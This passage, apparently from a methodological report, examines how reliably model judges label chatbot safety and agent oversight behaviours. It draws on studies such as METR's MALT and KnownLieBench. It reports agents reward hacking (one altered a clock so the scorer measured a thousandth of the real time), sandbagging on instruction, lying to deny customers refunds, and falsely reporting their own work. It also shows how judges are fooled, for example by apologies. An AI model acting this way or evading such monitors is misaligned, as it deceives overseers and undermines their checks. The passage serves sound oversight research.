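The judges agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether advice was safe. Much of this comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it. One dissenting judge can be enough to make alpha negative. If five judges always labeled advice "safe" and a sixth always labeled it "unsafe", pairs of judges would agree two-thirds of the time, but alpha would be −0.2.

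This is a dispute about policy, which a developer could settle by writing down whether the chatbot may estimate a credit score, and with what warnings. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the replies, gave every piece of advice the same safety label in all six languages tested, but this consistency doesn't show that its labels were right.

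Language mattered more for the violent requests. Alpha on safety was about 0.6 in English, French and Arabic, but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. In one case Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had each piece of advice rewritten in ten styles, and Gemini gave matching safety labels in only 78% of comparisons. Some of the differences in labels may be reasonable, because the rewrites included more confident and more cautious versions, and a hedged financial prediction is arguably safer than a confident one.

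### Labels that follow an apology

A judge can also respond to the wrong feature of a reply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges from 2023 and 2024. They took chatbot replies, many of them harmful, and added to each an opening sentence that apologised and declined to answer. A judge then compared each reply with and without that sentence, and the right answer was always a tie.

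GPT-4 Turbo almost always labeled the apologetic version safer, with a net preference of 97 percentage points. GPT-4o's net preference for it was 83 points. Command R had a net preference of 49 points for the other version, while the apology barely affected the larger Command R Plus.

In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from two chatbots. Adding the apology to all of one chatbot's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the replies mattered even more for some judges, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points. Invented citations lowered a chatbot's win rate by up to 8 points, and longer wording made little difference.

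Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. Suppose half the replies in a reference set are safe, 80% of the safe ones open with an apology, and none of the unsafe ones do. A judge that labels a reply safe only if it opens with an apology will match human labels on 90% of the set. It will also label dangerous instructions safe if they follow an apology, so a chatbot trained on its labels could learn to apologise and then give them.

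Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a panel of model judges was more robust than a single judge but still sensitive to features such as an apology in the reply. Newer judges may do better. A project can test this without human labels by adding an apology to a few hundred replies that comply with harmful requests and counting how many labels change.

### Reading a validation table

Papers that rely on an automated judge often include a small comparison with human labels. The comparison is most useful when it gives four counts: replies labeled unsafe by both people and the judge, by only people, by only the judge, and by neither. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the replies.

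Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether replies fulfilled dangerous requests and whether they refused harmless ones. The researchers labelled 80 replies themselves for the first question and 104 for the second, and agreed with the judge on 91% and 79%. Taking chance agreement as 50%, they calculated

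$$\kappa = \frac{0.91-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.79-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.58.$$

The 50% figure for chance agreement is correct for this sample because the judge called half of the replies unsafe. To get hard cases, the study used prompts on which the judge had labeled one model's reply safe and another's unsafe. If people call a share $q$ of the replies unsafe, chance agreement is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$, whatever $q$ is.

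Like alpha, kappa depends on the mix of items. If the judge and the researchers each called 10% of replies unsafe, 91% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.5.

The error rates may not carry over either. After training, the judge labeled only 2.9% of one model's replies to a set of jailbreaks as unsafe, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 3% of the safe replies there. Its 9% disagreement with the researchers probably overstates its errors on ordinary cases. But the sample could not include prompts where the judge gave both replies the same wrong label, so this check would miss a consistent error, such as always mislabeling a certain kind of harmful role-play as a refusal.

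The weaker result is also imprecise. With 104 replies, the 79% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so kappa could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.74. The agreement rate also doesn't show which way the judge erred. Irpan and colleagues overestimated how often their models refused harmless requests if the judge mistook helpful replies for refusals, and underestimated it if the judge missed refusals.

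In the other paper, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o on 300 replies in ten languages. People called 136 of the replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The researchers describe this as high agreement with a discrepancy of 4.6%, but the totals don't show whether people and GPT-4o called the same replies unsafe. All three columns below fit the published totals.

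| | Best case | Middling case | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 136 | 113 | 68 |
| Only people say unsafe | 0 | 23 | 68 |
| Only GPT-4o says unsafe | 14 | 37 | 82 |
| Both say safe | 150 | 127 | 82 |
| Agreement | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the most extreme case, where both called no reply unsafe in common, agreement would be under 5%. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3,150 replies, but again only by totals.

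Totals can show whether a judge overestimates a rate only if the sample resembles the full data, and this sample apparently doesn't. In the main results, GPT-4o labelled between 8% and 22% of the three trained models' replies unsafe, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 44 unsafe replies, not 150. The sample may have included extra unsafe replies, or the 150 may include replies that GPT-4o labelled "invalid", a third category missing from the table.

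The human labels can also be wrong, because people judged machine translations of the replies for less widely used languages. If a translation garbled a dangerous instruction, a person might label the reply safe even though GPT-4o had correctly labeled the original unsafe.

### What each label requires

For policy labels, people can stop labelling routine items once a judge has passed a demanding check. The project needs a written policy that settles the hard cases, and a reference set labelled by at least two people who know that policy well. The set needs enough violations to measure the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each kind of harm and each language. The judge's labels should also stay the same when someone adds an apology or changes the order of the replies. Requests about overt violence are the most promising place to start, since even judges with no policy agree fairly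 well on them. For financial or medical advice, the developer has to decide what is allowed before testing a judge can be very useful.

Even then, people should keep labelling a random sample, and the project should repeat the whole check when the policy changes or the judge has to label a new chatbot's replies.

Labels of perceived harm require more human input. If a project only needs to know whether most users would object, a model may replace human labelers after passing a replacement test against a sample of those users, provided that the users' alpha is at least 0.2. If the labels have to represent particular groups, the project should name the groups in advance, recruit about 100 members of each, and check that the model predicts the share of each group that objects. The DICES results don't show that any model can do this. Until a model passes this check, people must still provide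 these labels, though a project can use machine labels to make its estimates more precise, with a statistical correction based on the human labels.

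## Oversight labels

An annotator can usually read a chatbot's reply in a minute, but an oversight label may depend on hundreds of messages and on why a model behaved as it did. Four behaviours get most of the attention. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than the model can. Deception means misleading someone on purpose. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a task is a test, and a model that does so might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

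The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 records of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Most contained between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work. The researchers read a sample and used software to search for patterns. They found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These refusals would have been indistinguishable from other failures in the success rate. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because an annotator has to read the whole record to confirm that an agent never ran the test it claims to have passed.

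Even a careful reader can only infer a model's intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a stick insect, which creates false beliefs in observers without having a strategy. To call a model's deception strategic, an annotator must judge what the model would have done in other circumstances, and a single record can't show that. Models also readily play characters, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar is deceiving anyone.

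The same doubt affects the other labels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent that gave up on a task that people and other models had completed, even though it had about half of its budget left. The agent may have been sandbagging or may have misjudged its chances. Another agent noted in its code that a "real implementation" would do actual web searches. METR took this as a sign that the agent recognised it was being tested, but a programmer building a demonstration might write the same thing.

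Strict definitions remove some of the doubt. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told their judge to label a response deceptive only if it showed evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. Ordinary errors did not count, nor did deceptive plans that the model considered and rejected. The judge reached an F1 of 0.916 against human annotators. But it had to answer "no" when the evidence was thin, so it would undercount deception that leaves few traces.

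A false statement can also come from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which models act as customer-service agents with an incentive to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before the conversation, each model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and the researchers score it for deception only if it answers correctly. The question doesn't cover everything the agent might say, so an agent that knows about the refund may still be mistaken about a fee. When the researchers counted only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed, the deception rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7%.

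### METR's MALT dataset

METR had begun using judges to look for cheating in its evaluations, but had no reliable labels to test the judges with. In October 2025 it released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the records by hand and found that 1,014 were normal and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest. METR presumes the other 8,229 are normal, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong.

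That 6% amounts to about 490 runs. A perfect judge would flag all of them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 6%, so METR tests judges only on the reviewed runs.

Fewer than 200 of the 1,676 runs arose without prompting, including 103 cases of reward hacking. METR found the reward hacking through suspicious scores, keyword searches and some automatic classification, so it might have missed other cases. In most of the remaining runs, METR had instructed the model to misbehave. For sandbagging, it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had a second model remove any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning. The edited reasoning can read like a confession. In one run, the agent reasons that it wants "to be a weaker model". METR found no severe spontaneous sandbagging, so these staged cases may look quite different from real ones.

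METR's judges scored each run from 0 to 10. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of normal runs, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. If the 87% figure comes from about 103 cases, its margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points. Hiding the agents' reasoning from the judges made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

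The judges also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. It called this a "performance trick" in a comment. The judge, o4-mini, rated the run's cheating 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

### What 5% false alarms means when cheating is rare

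METR chose 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. But bad runs may make up half or more of a test set, and could be only a tiny share of runs in ordinary use. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT do not show how common these behaviours are.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 85% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 85 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, or 580 runs in total. Only about one flag in seven is correct. In general, with $r$ for the share of runs that involve cheating, $s$ for the share of cheats caught and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

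$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}.$$

The flags are far too inaccurate to serve as labels, but they are a good guide to which runs people should review. A team that reviews all 580 flagged runs will find 85 cheats. It would have to review about 8,500 randomly selected runs to find as many.

The other 15 cheats are among the 9,420 runs that the judge did not flag. If the team reads 200 of those runs at random, it has about a 73% chance of finding no cheats. It could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the judge missed at most about 140 cheats, so the true catch rate could be as low as 38%. A random sample of 1,000 runs would probably contain one or two cheats. If the team found one, it could conclude with the same confidence that the judge missed at most about 45 cheats and caught at least 65%.

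The team can concentrate on runs that scored just below the cut-off if it records each run's chance of selection. It still has to read some of the lowest-scoring runs, because o4-mini gave the altered clock a 0.

If the team only wants to know how common cheating is, it could correct the judge's count for sensitivity and specificity, but it would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the judge would flag 99 more honest runs, more than the number of cheating runs it catches.

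The cut-off may not transfer from one judge or task to another. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it separately for each judge and task type, because judges use different parts of the 0-to-10 scale.

### How recent studies checked their judges

Most studies that rely on a judge compare its decisions with people's on a small sample. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and scores how strongly a model shows it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that each contain a planted shortcut. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether agents that cheated had planned to hide the cheating. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and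 colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts between developers and coding agents in 20,574 real sessions.

| Study | What people checked | How the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 records | To cover 12 behaviours | Rank correlation of 0.86 for one judge and 0.75 for another |
| Prasad and colleagues | 31 runs, 25 of them usable | Mainly difficult cases | Each of two judges matched people on 19 |
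| KnownLieBench | 60 conversations | Sampled across eight kinds of customer service | Kappa of 0.82 for the chosen judge |
| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* | 150 cases of cheating | At random | 93% agreement, kappa of 0.83 |
| Tang and colleagues | 200 conflicts, and the detailed labels on 100 | At random | 93% of the conflicts were genuine, and 82% of the labels were right |

Bloom's correlations come from only 40 records, so their 95% intervals are wide, running from about 0.74 to 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from about 0.57 to 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The records cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, so they provide almost no evidence of how well either judge detects any one behaviour, such as sabotage. Gupta and colleagues also refined their prompts by studying these two judges' mistakes, and they think this partly explains why the two did best.

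A rank correlation also does not detect a constant bias. If a judge scored every record two points higher than people did, its rank correlation with them would still be perfect, but Bloom's main statistic, the share of records that score at least 7 out of 10, would rise. Gupta and colleagues compared low, middle and high scores, and found that Opus and people agreed most on the low and high ones.

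Small samples also make pass marks unreliable. KnownLieBench accepted a judge only if its kappa was at least 0.70 and its false positive rate at most 15% on each of two sets of 30 conversations. Two of the five candidates passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with a kappa of 0.64 on the first set, then scored a perfect 1.00 on the second. If about half the conversations contained lies, a kappa of 0.64 means five or six mistakes in 30 and 0.70 means four or five, so a single conversation could decide whether a judge passed.

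The 15% limit applies to the share of a judge's "lie" labels that people rejected. When lies are rare, that share can be much larger than the share of honest conversations the judge wrongly flags. In the example with 580 flags, the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, yet 85% of its flags are wrong. A judge could therefore meet the limit on a sample with many lies and far exceed it on ordinary conversations. The KnownLieBench results are somewhat reassuring. When the agents had no incentive to lie, the chosen judge found lies in at most 2.1% of any model's conversations, so its false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that.

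The choice of judge still affected the estimates. Four other judges relabelled some of the conversations, and all found more lying under instruction than under an incentive alone. But their estimates of the deception rate differed from the chosen judge's by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 20.

In Prasad and colleagues' study, the two judges agreed on 94% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. People checked 25 of the runs. The judges gave the same answer on 23 of these, and people rejected that answer on five. Each judge made six mistakes, so if their errors were independent, both should have been wrong on only one or two runs. The sample favoured difficult runs, so the judges' overall accuracy is probably higher than the 76% each achieved on it.

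Kappa can also be high when most of the disagreements run in one direction. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, the judge and a single human annotator disagreed on ten of the 150 cases. The published figures imply that in eight or nine of the ten, only the judge called the agent's reasoning deceptive. The judge's rate of deceptive reasoning would then be 28% or 29%, compared with the annotator's 24%. Without a second human annotator, we can't tell whether the judge or the first annotator was closer to the truth.

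In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had two people label 120 items each. Their judges agreed with the people on 88% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 93%, so the judges were nearly as good as another person.

### Coding agents in real use

Tang and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a judge's positive findings are genuine, but they had to filter the findings first. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 apparent conflicts from the sessions. The researchers read 100 of these and found that the model sometimes flagged behaviour the developer had accepted, or a fault by the agent that the record didn't show. A second pass by the same model removed 46% of the conflicts. Two people then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining conflicts and confirmed 93% of them (95% interval, 89% to 96%).

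The evidence about missed conflicts is weaker. Two people read 30 sessions and rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The study also counts a problem only if the developer objected to it. Agents' false reports about their own work make up 23% of the conflicts, but this excludes any false report that the developer believed, since the developer would have had no reason to object.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each conflict's form, cause, severity and resolution, and it matched the final human labels 82% of the time. Two people produced those labels by first agreeing on 78% of them and then settling their disagreements. If they always settled on one of the two original answers, each person matched the final labels about 89% of the time on average. This is a fairer benchmark for the model than the 78%. On severity, the model matched the final labels 64% of the time, compared with about 86% for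 a person by the same reasoning. The people had initially agreed on severity only 71% of the time and on cause only 65%, so both definitions need work before anyone automates those labels.

### When facts should replace opinion

A file log can show whether an agent edited a test, so there is no reason to settle the question by majority vote.

Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, show whether its program works beyond the examples it was given. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, combines hidden tests with a check for edited test files and a panel of judges. A person reviews a solution if any of the three methods flags it. The researchers think it unlikely that many cheats escape all three. They could test this by reading a random sample of unflagged solutions.

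Other labels can be checked against similar standards. A proof-checking program can verify each step of a formal proof, although a person still has to confirm that the proof answers the question asked. Annotators can mark each step of a written calculation as right or wrong, which exposes correct answers reached by invalid steps. KnownLieBench takes the outcome of each conversation from the simulated company's records, so an agent that says it has issued a refund gets credit only if it did.

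Researchers can also design a task so that cheating can be detected from the scores. In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, every item in the public test has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. An agent can score well by copying those answers, but this doesn't work on a hidden test with no copies. Among runs on this task and a similar one, the typical gap in error between the public and hidden tests was 1.005 for runs the judges labelled as cheating and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, though, so the difference doesn't independently validate their labels. A project could withhold such scores from the judge and use them to check its labels.

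Some factual labels also need a threshold. In another task, the right answers are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%. The smallest version has only 20 public test items, and a guesser would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The largest version has 20,000 test items, so even 52% would be very unlikely by chance. Prasad and colleagues' judges disagreed about how much luck to allow, and their kappa on this task was only 0.52.

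Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom against known instructions. They secretly told models to show one of ten quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell each from the same model without the instruction. It succeeded for nine quirks but failed to distinguish the tenth, self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Such tests show that a judge can recognise a behaviour, but a model following an instruction may display it more openly than one that acquired it in training.

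None of these standards establishes intent. An agent that edited a test might have had permission, and a program can fail a hidden test because of an unintentional bug. Whether the behavior was cheating or deception therefore has to be labeled separately.

### When the judge and the agent are related

Developers often use one of their own models to judge another. If training has left a model unable to recognise a certain trick as cheating, a copy of that model will probably miss the trick when an agent uses it. A judge might also be lenient towards work that resembles its own.

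Leniency toward related agents would distort comparisons, just as convincing closing messages do. If a judge catches 85% of the cheats by an unrelated agent but only 60% of those by a related one, the related agent will appear to cheat about 30% less often even if both cheat equally often. Testing the judge on about 50 known cheats from each agent would usually reveal a gap that large.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether judges are lenient toward their own model family by comparing how a Claude judge and a GPT judge labelled agents from each family. The estimated effects were about 1 and 2.5 percentage points, neither statistically significant, and the intervals make an effect much above 5 points unlikely. GLM-5.2, a judge from an unrelated family, labelled 59.5% of the runs as cheating, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. These results are good evidence against strong favouritism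 on these tasks, where the judges could see the hidden scores. All three judges could still share blind spots, and Kohli's results with nine judges make this likely.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation adds another risk, since models can learn to produce what the judge favours. KnownLieBench fine-tuned a small Llama model on conversations selected with GPT-5.1's labels, then used GPT-5.1 to evaluate the result. The model did not clearly lie more or less often when it had an incentive. But in conversations without an incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%, whether the training favoured lying or honesty. The intervals are wide, and the paper lists the use of one judge for both purposes as a limitation.

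### Which oversight labels a model may supply

Software can label anything that a log, a hidden test or a proof checker can verify, and people need only confirm that the check measures the right thing. A model judge can also label explicit statements, such as an agent's refusal or a remark that it is probably being tested, once the judge's labels on a random sample have passed a check. These labels cover only what the agent wrote, so they miss cases where an agent recognises a test without mentioning it.

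People should review labels for reward hacking, false reports and deception when the evidence is in the record but needs interpretation. At the rates in the example, they would read all 580 flagged runs and about 1,000 unflagged ones. Only reviewed runs should enter a reference set as confirmed cheats. The project should repeat the check for each new agent. People first have to agree more with each other about cause and severity.

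Nobody can yet validate labels for sandbagging or evaluation awareness when the behavior leaves no trace, or for deception when the record doesn't show what the model knew. METR points out that skilled sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, and suggests comparing performance across many tasks instead of reading single records. An unexplained drop in performance would justify an investigation but not prove intent. Asad and colleagues often exposed deception by asking models how likely their answers were to be true, but some models trained to give false answers in response to a trigger rated those answers as probably true. Until researchers can test judges on confirmed cases that arose naturally, a judge's failure to find hidden sandbagging is little evidence that there is none.
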